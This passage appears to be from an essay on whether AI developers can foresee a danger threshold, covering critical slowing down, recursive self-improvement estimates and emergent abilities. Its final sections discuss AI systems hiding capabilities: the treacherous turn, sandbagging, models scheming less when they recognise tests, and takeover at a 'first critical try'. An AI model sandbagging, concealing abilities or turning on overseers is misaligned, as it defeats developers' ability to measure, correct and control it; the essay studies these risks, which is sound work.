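The method did much worse on honey bees. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with parasitic mites and collapsed, while the other five were treated and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. The researchers calculated how often a collapsing hive showed a stronger upward trend in variance or autocorrelation than a surviving one, essentially the same comparison that produced the drones' 59% and 76%.

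The figure for variance was 32% with daily averages and 53% with the full data, and for autocorrelation it was 48% and 38%. The statistics often rose in the collapsing hives, as theory predicts, but they rose in the healthy hives too. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 57% and 66%. But when Proverbio and colleagues used the full data to test an alarm triggered by that fall, it eventually went off in all ten hives, including the healthy ones.

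Ten hives provide only 25 pairs to compare, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The simulations give a more general reason for doubt. A standard model of a colony whose foraging bees die at an increasing rate does have a tipping point, and the bees recover more slowly near it. Yet Proverbio and colleagues found no lasting, statistically significant signal in a year of simulated data. With frequent readings, the signal took about 1,600 days to appear, long after a real beekeeper would have known the outcome.

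Theory also predicts when the method will fail. Critical slowing down appears when gradual changes in conditions move a system towards its tipping point, but not when a large random shock tips a system that was still stable or when conditions change too fast for the system to settle. Seasons and slowly varying noise can produce similar signals. Proverbio and colleagues suspect that several of these problems affected the hives. Mite infestations can worsen quickly, the temperature readings were already strongly correlated from one moment to the next, and temperature is an imperfect guide to how many bees are left.

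To use the method on AI, people would need something that recovers from shocks. Human oversight might qualify. An agent does something it shouldn't, a monitor or a person notices, and somebody corrects it. If control were weakening, corrections would take longer, and the effects of one failure would linger until the next. Companies may already collect enough data to look for this. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed more than a billion decisions by its own agents in August 2026, and its monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in a month. Developers would also need to know how long each failure took to correct, and to have records from a time when they were sure that control was sound.

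The pace of change may be a bigger obstacle. A new model changes what agents can do all at once, and oversight may not have settled before the next model arrives. A model that could switch off its monitor on its first day would be a shock of the kind that gives no warning. And even if developers found a clear trend, they wouldn't know how often it was a false alarm. For drones, the researchers could compare flights that ended badly with flights that didn't. There is no such collection of AI projects, some of which are known to have passed the danger threshold. (The readings would also have to come from something that the model couldn't manipulate.)

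### When AI research would sustain itself

The point at which AI research begins to sustain itself is easier to look for in advance, because the critical value is known from theory. If the feedback gain k stays below 1, an initial push leads to total progress of 1/(1 − k) times its size, but if k is 1 or more, total progress has no limit.

| Feedback gain k | Total progress from a push of one unit | Progress after five rounds, counting the push as the first |
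|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | no limit | 5.0 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 6.1 |

This resembles critical slowing down, because the effects of each push last longer as k approaches 1, just as each shock lasts longer as a approaches 1. If k started at 0.6 and rose by 0.05 with every new model, the total effect of a push would go from 2.5 to 5 after four models and to 10 after six, two models before k reached 1. Developers who could measure that effect would get a fairly clear warning. But if a single model raised k from 0.6 to 1.1, every earlier measurement would have been 2.5.

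The last column shows a problem that remains even if k rises smoothly. After five rounds, a gain of 0.9 has produced 4.1 units of progress and a gain of 1.1 has produced 6.1, although only the first process will fade out. If a round is a generation of models, people who judge k by how fast AI is improving could take several generations to tell the two apart. Estimating k from its causes would be better.

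Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attempt this. They ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. In their model, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The gain is the product of the three links:

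k = return to research effort × extra effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability) and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is set at 1. The measure of capability is an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks. A model gains about 6.5 points on it whenever computing power or algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). So k reaches 1 when one more point of capability adds 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so k would reach 1 at Anthropic if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

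There is hardly any direct evidence on how much each point adds to engineers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from model scores and staff reports. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a k of just under 0.6. At that value, AI research would not sustain itself, but any outside push would already have more than twice its direct effect.

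Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55. The other numbers are uncertain as well. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Putting these alternatives into their formula gives very different gains:

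| Reported speed-up from AI | k if algorithmic efficiency triples each year | k if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 1.55 times | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The top right figure probably overstates the gain. It combines the highest estimates of two quantities, and it assumes that speeding up people's work speeds up all of research, including experiments that have to wait for computing power. Still, published numbers can produce a figure above 1. Suppose that, on the scale from 0 to 100, k rises by 0.01 per unit and the danger threshold is where k reaches 1. Developers at 60 who knew that k was exactly 0.6 would know that the threshold was at 100 and that the next ten units were safe. If their readings of k ranged from 0.18 to 1.18, the threshold could be anywhere from 82 units ahead of them to 18 behind.

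An average can also hide a recent rise. Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity over the first 12 of those 16 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average gain would still be 0.56, but the gain over the last four points would be 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return to capability is increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It is reasonable to conclude from the paper that k was probably below 1 on average, but rash to infer how far below 1 the gain is today.

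Reaching 1 does not necessarily start an endless acceleration. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's computing needs, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) expect AI agents to do well where they can cheaply try many ideas, such as finding better prompts, and to struggle more with the initial large-scale training of a model, where testing a change takes a long time and a lot of money.

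A growth spurt could still carry developers past the danger threshold if they were already close to it. They could also cross it with k well below 1, since more computing power and human research would still make models more capable. So measuring k can give warning of only one of the ways capability could outrun safeguards.

### Measurements from inside the laboratories

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. The people best placed to judge the speedup therefore also have the most at stake in the result.

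Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes its method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. The grades run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

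By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though it had not reached AL5 in any of the work the company measured. This rise doesn't translate directly into a feedback gain. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, and at 90% ten times. Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, but supervision takes time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The index could therefore rise a lot before research became much faster, which would make it a useful early sign, provided that AI took over the remaining tasks gradually.

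Nobody outside Anthropic can yet check such figures properly. The company chose the tasks, and its own model graded them. METR (2026) reviewed the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the number of people surveyed and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and noted that its own research had found people to be bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to that of its employees, which would answer part of this criticism.

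Estimates of how fast models are improving depend on when one assumes the trend changed, which limits their use as a warning sign. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it changed with Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview. The second figure depends almost entirely on one model's jump. Only results from later models can show whether that jump began an acceleration or was a single leap in an otherwise steady trend.

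Anthropic's version of the capability index gives different results from Epoch AI's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that this is because Anthropic's includes more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding matters more for a feedback loop. His reason is sensible, but using Anthropic's index again means relying on the company's own numbers.

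*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It also finds that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Some of the missing evidence would be easy to provide. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the extra research effort from one more point of capability depends on how many additional AI researchers that point is worth and what share of research spending goes on running AI researchers. Older studies put the first at the equivalent of 15% to 30% more researchers.

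At the top of that range, k would reach 1 when the share passed about half of all research spending. At the bottom, k would never reach 1. If algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, k would reach 1 at a share of about a quarter at the top of the range and about half at the bottom. Knowing a company's actual share could therefore narrow the possibilities a good deal, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but a rise of that size could have taken that share from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

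## Whether dangerous capabilities arrive gradually or suddenly

Measuring the feedback gain, or any dangerous ability, gives no warning if the next model raises it abruptly. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether AI abilities really emerge abruptly or only appear to.

### Jumps in the scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples. In one, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on short sums stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The scores of Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion.

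In one case, researchers misinterpreted a lack of improvement as models grew. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance on a test that asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested trying another. But Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, beat chance at 540 billion parameters. The next smaller PaLM had 62 billion.

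Techniques for improving a model's performance can also start to work only once models are large enough. Asking models to write out their reasoning outperformed ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more, and training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Anyone who tried these techniques on small models therefore had good reason to abandon them.

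Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their findings, that strict scoring can hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, they found small models already giving more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. They didn't think this settled the matter, because the hidden improvement didn't reveal the scale at which the scores would jump.

### All-or-nothing scoring

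In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) tested predictions based on the objection. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps came from two scoring methods. One gives a point only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted how many digits GPT-3 models got wrong, the jump in arithmetic became a steady improvement. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They could also create jumps by changing the scoring. For example, an image model that improved smoothly seemed to improve suddenly when it got a point only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

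Their explanation fits in one line. If a task has L steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and one failure ruins everything, then

chance of completing the task = p^L

| Success on each step | Success on a 4-step task | Success on a 32-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 66% | 3% |
| 95% | 81% | 19% |
| 98% | 92% | 52% |
| 99% | 96% | 72% |

Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the same model. Its success rate on single steps can improve from 90% to 99% while its success rate on whole 32-step tasks rises from 3% to 72%. For a dangerous task, the second measure is often the one that matters, since an attacker who gets through 31 of 32 steps still doesn't have the data.

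The table also shows how easily a test can miss the early stages. At 80% per step, a model succeeds on the long task about once in 1,260 attempts. A developer who runs 100 attempts has a 92% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model can't do the task. A 4-step version would have shown the ability developing.

The jump doesn't even require a new model. If an agent that succeeds on 90% of steps can notice a failure and try again once, with the same chance as before, its success rate per step becomes 99%. A change to the software around the model could thus take it from 3% to 72%. (Real steps aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and some failures leave no second chance.)

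Suppose developers at 60 on the scale from 0 to 100 find that their model fails at 4% of the steps in a task, and that this rate halves with every ten units of advance. Suppose also that people would lose reliable control once a model could complete a certain attack half the time. The danger threshold is at 69 if the attack takes 32 steps and at 85 if it takes 100. The developers can rule out a ten-step attack, which would put the threshold at 53, because they have already reached 60 safely. So developers can measure a smooth trend and still misplace the threshold by 16 units, because they don't know what failure rate is dangerous. They would be even worse off if they had measured the wrong thing.

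Stanford HAI's account of this research, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, contains the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That claim goes well beyond the research. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some reported emergent abilities appear to come from the analysis, and that they don't claim language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Better measures do make some forecasts possible. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 sets of training data, in which continuous measures made results on several well-known tests more than 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the final computing power. However, the experiment's purpose was to choose between sets of training data, and it used existing tests. The paper also describes work by Snell and colleagues, who trained small models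 directly on a task so that the ability appeared at a smaller scale than usual, and used the shift to predict when it would emerge. Developers could do the same for a dangerous ability they had already thought of.

### The same size, with different luck

Researchers usually train one model at each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of tiny models at each size. These differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. The researchers trained them to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

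At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose suddenly at the smallest size that could learn the task, then grew gradually as size increased. A researcher who trained one model per size would see a jump wherever the result happened to switch from the unsuccessful group to the successful one, while another researcher using different random seeds might see a smooth rise.

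Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5, which they trained further after randomising part of it. Of 80 versions with half a billion parameters, some never learned how to answer a multiple-choice question and scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All 80 versions with 1.5 billion parameters reached at least 25%. The smaller versions still split into two groups on a continuous measure. This is evidence against the view that jumps disappear under smooth scoring, although learning an answer format is a modest ability.

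Luck also affects when an ability appears during training, as Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of public language models with 154 saved snapshots of each training run, using ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all those with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely among models of the same size. In the runs they plotted, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive snapshots, which are 1,000 steps apart except at the very start of the 143,000-step run.

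Baherwani and colleagues partly explained the leap. A language model has many attention heads, components that pick out which earlier words matter for predicting the next one. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the snapshot just after the leap into the snapshot just before it, and the earlier model gained most of the ability. It had lacked only a few parts, so its failure on the test was very little indication of how close it was to succeeding.

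Randomness of this kind makes surviving an advance weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that a fifth of all training runs at level 60 would produce a model that people couldn't control. After one developer reaches 60 safely, the next run at that level still carries the same risk. If ten developers each train one model there, the chance that at least one is uncontrollable is 89%. Under truncation, level 60 would count as safe after the first success, just as a water level does for farmers who have reached it before. Even ten safe runs in a row would not rule out a considerable danger, because they would still happen about one time in twenty if 26% of runs were dangerous.

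Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the dispute over scoring overlooks the nature of neural networks, which he regards as complex systems whose abilities can't be derived from the behaviour of single neurons. He cites a finding that changing one initial parameter by about one part in ten billion can matter as much as choosing all of them afresh, which fits the results on random seeds. Emergence may still be foreseeable, because a process can be very sensitive to its starting conditions and yet show signs of where it is heading once it is under way.

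### Forecasting an ability during training

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) claims to have found such a sign and measured how much warning it gives. He worked alone with one consumer graphics card, so his models were tiny. He trained 30 of them, each with two layers, on an artificial language under identical settings. Each abruptly became able to continue repeated sequences at some point between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training.

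An attention head that attends to the preceding word formed before the ability appeared. Once a score for this head passed a set level, the ability appeared about 975 steps later, roughly 15% of the training needed to reach it. Howe used 15 of the models to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within that interval in all of the other 15. Overall prediction error ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps' notice. He also trained 15 models that couldn't acquire the ability, because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and the score didn't pass the set level in any of them.

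He then committed publicly to the rule before training new models. It was right for ten out of ten wider models and for nine out of ten that learned a different language. But he also found two ways to break it. In a language where looking at the preceding word was useful for another reason, the rule gave false alarms for all ten models, none of which could ever acquire the ability. Requiring an early improvement in behaviour as well removed those false alarms. Halving either the size of each training adjustment or the amount of data behind it also more than doubled the warning time.

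A ratio predicted when the ability would appear better than a fixed delay did. Across 80 runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off, and nearly always between 1.11 and 1.36 times. In a final blind test, it appeared within that range for all five models. If a precursor signal for the danger threshold followed the same ratio on the scale from 0 to 100 and began at 50, the threshold would probably lie between 55.5 and 68. Developers could continue to 55 with little risk and would have good reason to stop there.

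Howe says he has not shown that the method works for frontier models. He could use it only because researchers already knew which component forms before this ability, and they know of no such component for most of the abilities that worry people. A frontier developer also trains one model at a time, so it has no similar models from which to learn how much warning the alarm usually gives, and no models known to lack the ability on which to test for false alarms. The developer would also have to recalibrate the alarm after changing the training recipe.

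The experiments on random seeds face a similar limit. The Pythia models had at most 410 million parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Larger models did learn more reliably, which might suggest that luck matters less at the frontier, but the abilities tested were well within their reach. A dangerous ability would first appear at the edge of what the largest models can do, and Zhao and colleagues saw models of the same size split into two groups near that edge. The percentages and warning times from tiny models shouldn't be applied to larger models. The experiments still give a reason not to be reassured by a smooth overall trend, since individual abilities jumped in these models while their overall error fell smoothly.

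### What frontier records would have predicted

Three records of frontier models show how well an observer could have predicted the next step. The steadiest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the feedback gain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated, using data to the end of 2025, that the index was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate an observer would have expected a score of about 166 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

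Such forecasts fail when the pace changes. Epoch AI found that progress became about 90% faster after April 2024. Someone who extended the slower pace from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 would have expected only about 153 by September 2026.

Even a correct forecast of the index doesn't reveal what the next model will be able to do. Baherwani and colleagues think their results support the hypothesis that models learn many separate skills abruptly, and that the total looks smooth because there are so many. If a model learned 1,000 skills at scattered moments, its total would rise steadily, and any one of those skills could be the dangerous one. Having a correct forecast is like knowing that developers are at 60 and will be at 70 by a certain month. Under the uniform prior, they still have a 25% chance of crossing the threshold on the way.

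Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, have risen much less steadily. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. The last figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation treats it as the like-for-like figure because it was obtained with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

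In March, an observer had one score near zero and could not tell whether the next would be 1% or 30%. By late July there was a second score, and a straight line through the two predicted about 40% for early September. Assuming instead that the odds of success (the score divided by 100% minus the score) would keep multiplying at the same rate gave a prediction between 60% and 68%, depending on the starting day in March. The second method was far more accurate, but it is easy to prefer it after seeing the result.

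On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A perfect forecast of the standard score would still have underestimated this result by 37 points.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after releasing Opus 4.6, completed all 32 in three of ten attempts.

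This record, which gave partial credit for progress towards something people had already identified as dangerous, was the most useful warning of the three. If each step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, completing an average of 16 steps implies about a 95% chance of success per step and a 22% chance of finishing. An observer who made this calculation would have expected complete attacks almost immediately. A success rate of about 96% per step is enough to finish three attempts in ten.

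The average of 16 would also fit a model that always got stuck at step 17 because it lacked one skill. Such a model would have no chance of finishing, but its successor might finish every time after learning that skill. The observer would need to know where each attempt stopped to tell these cases apart. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

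### Chimpanzees, humans and the moon

In all three records, people were measuring AI systems as they improved. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare chimpanzees and humans, a case where nobody was taking measurements. They imagine an observer who sees only the two species' brains and would struggle to tell which species will reach the moon. They don't claim to know that AI has critical thresholds of this kind, but they argue that seeing smooth underlying change wouldn't let us rule them out.

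The change in abilities from chimpanzees to humans may have been more gradual than the moon landing suggests. Walking on the moon is a very long task with an all-or-nothing score. People with brains like ours lived for some 300,000 years before anyone did it, and in the meantime they accumulated tools, writing and science. An observer who had followed toolmaking or language might have seen gradual progress. The species in between are also extinct, so comparing chimpanzees with humans is like comparing a small model with a large one without results for the sizes in between.

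So the example is weak evidence that abilities jumped as brains grew, but better evidence that a smooth change can have enormous consequences nobody would have thought to look for. An observer three million years ago could have measured the quality of stone tools without suspecting that the trend would eventually lead to spacecraft. Measuring success on single steps has the same limit if nobody knows which longer task the steps will make possible.

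AI advances further between measurements than brains did, even though people measure AI far more often than anyone measured evolution. Researchers test new models within days, and they test what the models do, whereas the imagined observer could see only brains. But brains took several million years to quadruple in size, passing through every intermediate size. Google went from a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters to one trained with ten times as much computation, and the ability to compare the meanings of words appeared somewhere in that gap.

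Developers can close such gaps by testing a model repeatedly during training. If a dangerous ability goes from absent to reliable over two units of the scale, a test every ten units has a 20% chance of catching it partway, and a test every unit is certain to. The tests have to measure the right ability, though, and they may catch it only after it has begun to emerge.

Howe's models are a small counterexample to the idea that looking at a brain reveals nothing. He tested them every few steps, and their behaviour improved gradually before the jump, but this didn't indicate when the jump would come. The warning came from inside the network, in a place he knew to check because earlier researchers had watched the same ability appear in other models and worked out which part formed first.

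## Whether an AI system could hide how close it is

Unlike drones, beehives or Howe's tiny models, an AI system that understands its situation might behave differently because somebody is measuring it. If it had goals that its developers would want to remove, it would have a reason to seem weaker or more obedient than it was. The developers' evidence about the danger threshold would then depend partly on what the system let them see.

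### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical period in which AI becomes safer as it gets smarter. Smarter driverless cars have fewer accidents, and military robots with better aim do less accidental damage. Researchers then test a general AI in a closed environment and find that it behaves better as they make it more intelligent. They let it out, and it turns on them. Greater intelligence had improved its behavior, but only while it was too weak to gain anything by behaving badly.

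A weak AI system with goals of its own does best by cooperating, because people can still switch it off or retrain it. Once it is strong enough, it no longer needs their goodwill and may stop cooperating, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Below the threshold, we would therefore see good behaviour both from a system that shares its developers' aims and from one that is waiting until it is strong enough to pursue its own.

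The same result could come about in other ways. A system that expects its developers to replace it with a successor that has similar goals might fail in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who investigate draw the wrong lesson and trust the successor more. Or the system might not be pretending early on. Bostrom's example is a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money, but then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

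The electrode case gives especially little warning, because until the system thinks of electrodes it has nothing to hide, and even a perfect lie detector would pass it. Nate Soares makes a similar point in *Truth and Advantage*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He describes an AI that discovers an inconvenient truth, that the Earth is round. It discovers this because it has got better at working things out from hints, not because it was waiting for its operators to stop monitoring its thoughts.

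Soares was responding to a draft by Holden Karnofsky, whose Cold Takes post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why an AI that passes its tests may still be unsafe. He names the first after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won seven Tours de France and seemed unusually clean until investigators exposed his doping years later. If an AI deceives people less often after training, it may have become more honest or merely harder to catch. The second is named after King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he had given them his kingdom. An AI might likewise behave well only while people have power over it. Third, Karnofsky compares testing today's AI to testing medicines on mice, since weak systems may be incapable of the behaviour researchers need to study. Fourth, he compares planning for AI far more capable than people to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials,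 because nobody has experience of either.

Models can now deceive people in experiments, which lets researchers study how they do it. This has eased the lab mice problem since Karnofsky wrote about it, but the models' ability to deceive has also made the Lance Armstrong problem harder.

Karnofsky discusses Volkswagen, whose engines turned on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators found this out by testing cars on the road and working out how the cheating device operated. Nobody can safely give an AI the equivalent of a road test, which would mean offering it a real opportunity to take power.

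Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) mainly uses “first critical try” to mean the first time that an AI system could take over the world if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on the system choosing not to take over, rather than on its being unable to. Carlsmith points out that people won't necessarily know when this moment has come. He adds in a footnote that there may not be a single moment, since each new system might be more likely to succeed than the last.

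Several AI systems might also be able to take over together when none could alone. Carlsmith includes cases where the systems don't coordinate, but seek power at around the same time and overwhelm people's ability to correct them. Even an accurate test of one model could then fail to detect the danger.

Carlsmith argues that people can still learn from failures that don't destroy them, including a takeover attempt that they catch. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first try because they had practised in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to learn from. One reason to doubt that AI developers can do the same is that an AI, unlike a rocket, might work against their attempts to learn about its motives, for example by behaving well in tests so that it gets deployed.

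Concealment also weakens the evidence from survival. Suppose developers jump from 0 to 60 under the uniform prior, which gives them a 60% chance of crossing the threshold. Suppose also that half of the systems past the threshold would reveal it at once, and the other half would hide it for as long as it suited them. If the developers see no trouble, there is a 43% chance that they have crossed. In the earlier example with a random delay averaging six months, a year without trouble reduced the chance to 17%. Here even ten years without trouble would leave it at 43%, because the systems that hid on the first day would still be hiding.

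### Sandbagging, recognised tests and missed abilities

One reason developers can underestimate a system is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Some models did this when researchers told them that high scores would restrict their deployment. A model that developers measure at 60 might therefore really be at 75.

A model can recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and still show its full ability. If it also behaves better during the test than it would in ordinary use, the developers are right that they are at 60 but wrong about what the model would do at that point.

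Testers can also miss an ability that the system isn't hiding if they prompt it badly, allow too little time or use unsuitable software. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how large this effect can be, and it gives no reason to suspect that the model was holding back.

A low score doesn't show whether testers missed an ability, the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, or the model failed on purpose. Better prompts and more time will help with the first problem and more realistic tests with the second, but neither remedy will necessarily work against the third. A higher score under better conditions doesn't prove that the model was failing on purpose before, since an honest model may improve too. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that testers could not reliably tell models that concealed their abilities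 from harmless ones.

These problems also affect measured trends differently. If poor testing makes every model seem ten units weaker than it is, developers will misjudge how close they are to the threshold but can still see how fast they are advancing. But if models begin to sandbag only once they are capable enough to recognize a reason to, progress will seem to slow just when it becomes dangerous.

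### An alarm that fails when it matters most

Suppose concealment cuts the test's hit rate in the earlier alarm example from 80% to 20%. Of a thousand groups of developers at 60, 250 are about to cross the threshold, and the test is silent for 200 of them. It is also silent for 675 of the 750 safe groups, the same number as without concealment. Silence therefore lowers the risk from 25% to only 23%, compared with 7% without concealment.

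An alarm also becomes less reliable. It sounds for 50 groups that are about to cross and 75 that aren't, so only 40% of those groups are in danger, down from 73%. If concealment cut the hit rate to 5%, the test would be worse than useless, because it would be more likely to sound for a safe group than for an endangered one. A group that heard no alarm would then have a 26% chance of being in danger, slightly higher than before the test. Developers who didn't know this would still find the silence reassuring.

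The effect of concealment probably wouldn't be the same at every level. Planning ahead and understanding what people expect would make a system more dangerous and also help it conceal things. Suppose developers test before each step of ten units and continue if there is no alarm. The test catches 80% of nearby thresholds when they are at level 60, 50% at 70 and 20% at 80.

| Level reached safely | Chance of crossing in the next ten units, before the test | After silence, if the hit rate stays at 80% | After silence, if the hit rate falls to 50% and then 20% |
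|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 7% | 7% |
| 70 | 33% | 10% | 22% |
| 80 | 50% | 18% | 47% |

At 80, developers who still trusted the original hit rate would estimate the risk of the next step at 18%, when it was really 47%. With no test at all, they would estimate it at 50%, which is much closer. Developers at 60 who planned to go as far as 90, but to stop for good at the first alarm, would have a 32% chance of crossing the threshold, compared with 75% without a test and 14% with a test that kept working.

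Repeating a test doesn't help much here, because it keeps missing the same dangerous systems. Suppose a test never gives false alarms and catches four in five dangerous systems, while the rest always hide successfully. If a system has a 25% chance of being dangerous, passing the test once lowers that to 6%, and passing it a hundred times leaves it at 6%. To lower the risk further, developers would need a different kind of test that the hiding systems couldn't also pass.

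### Recognising tests and hiding reasons

The evidence that models recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that they use this to hide dangerous abilities. In a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental run. In its introduction to an interview with Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, 80,000 Hours reports that models tend to scheme less when they think they are being tested, perhaps to avoid revealing that they are deceptive.

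Another possible explanation is that the models behave better on prompts that look like tests because those prompts resemble the ones on which they learned to behave well. In either case the tests make the model look better behaved than it is, but this explanation does not require the model to be hiding anything.

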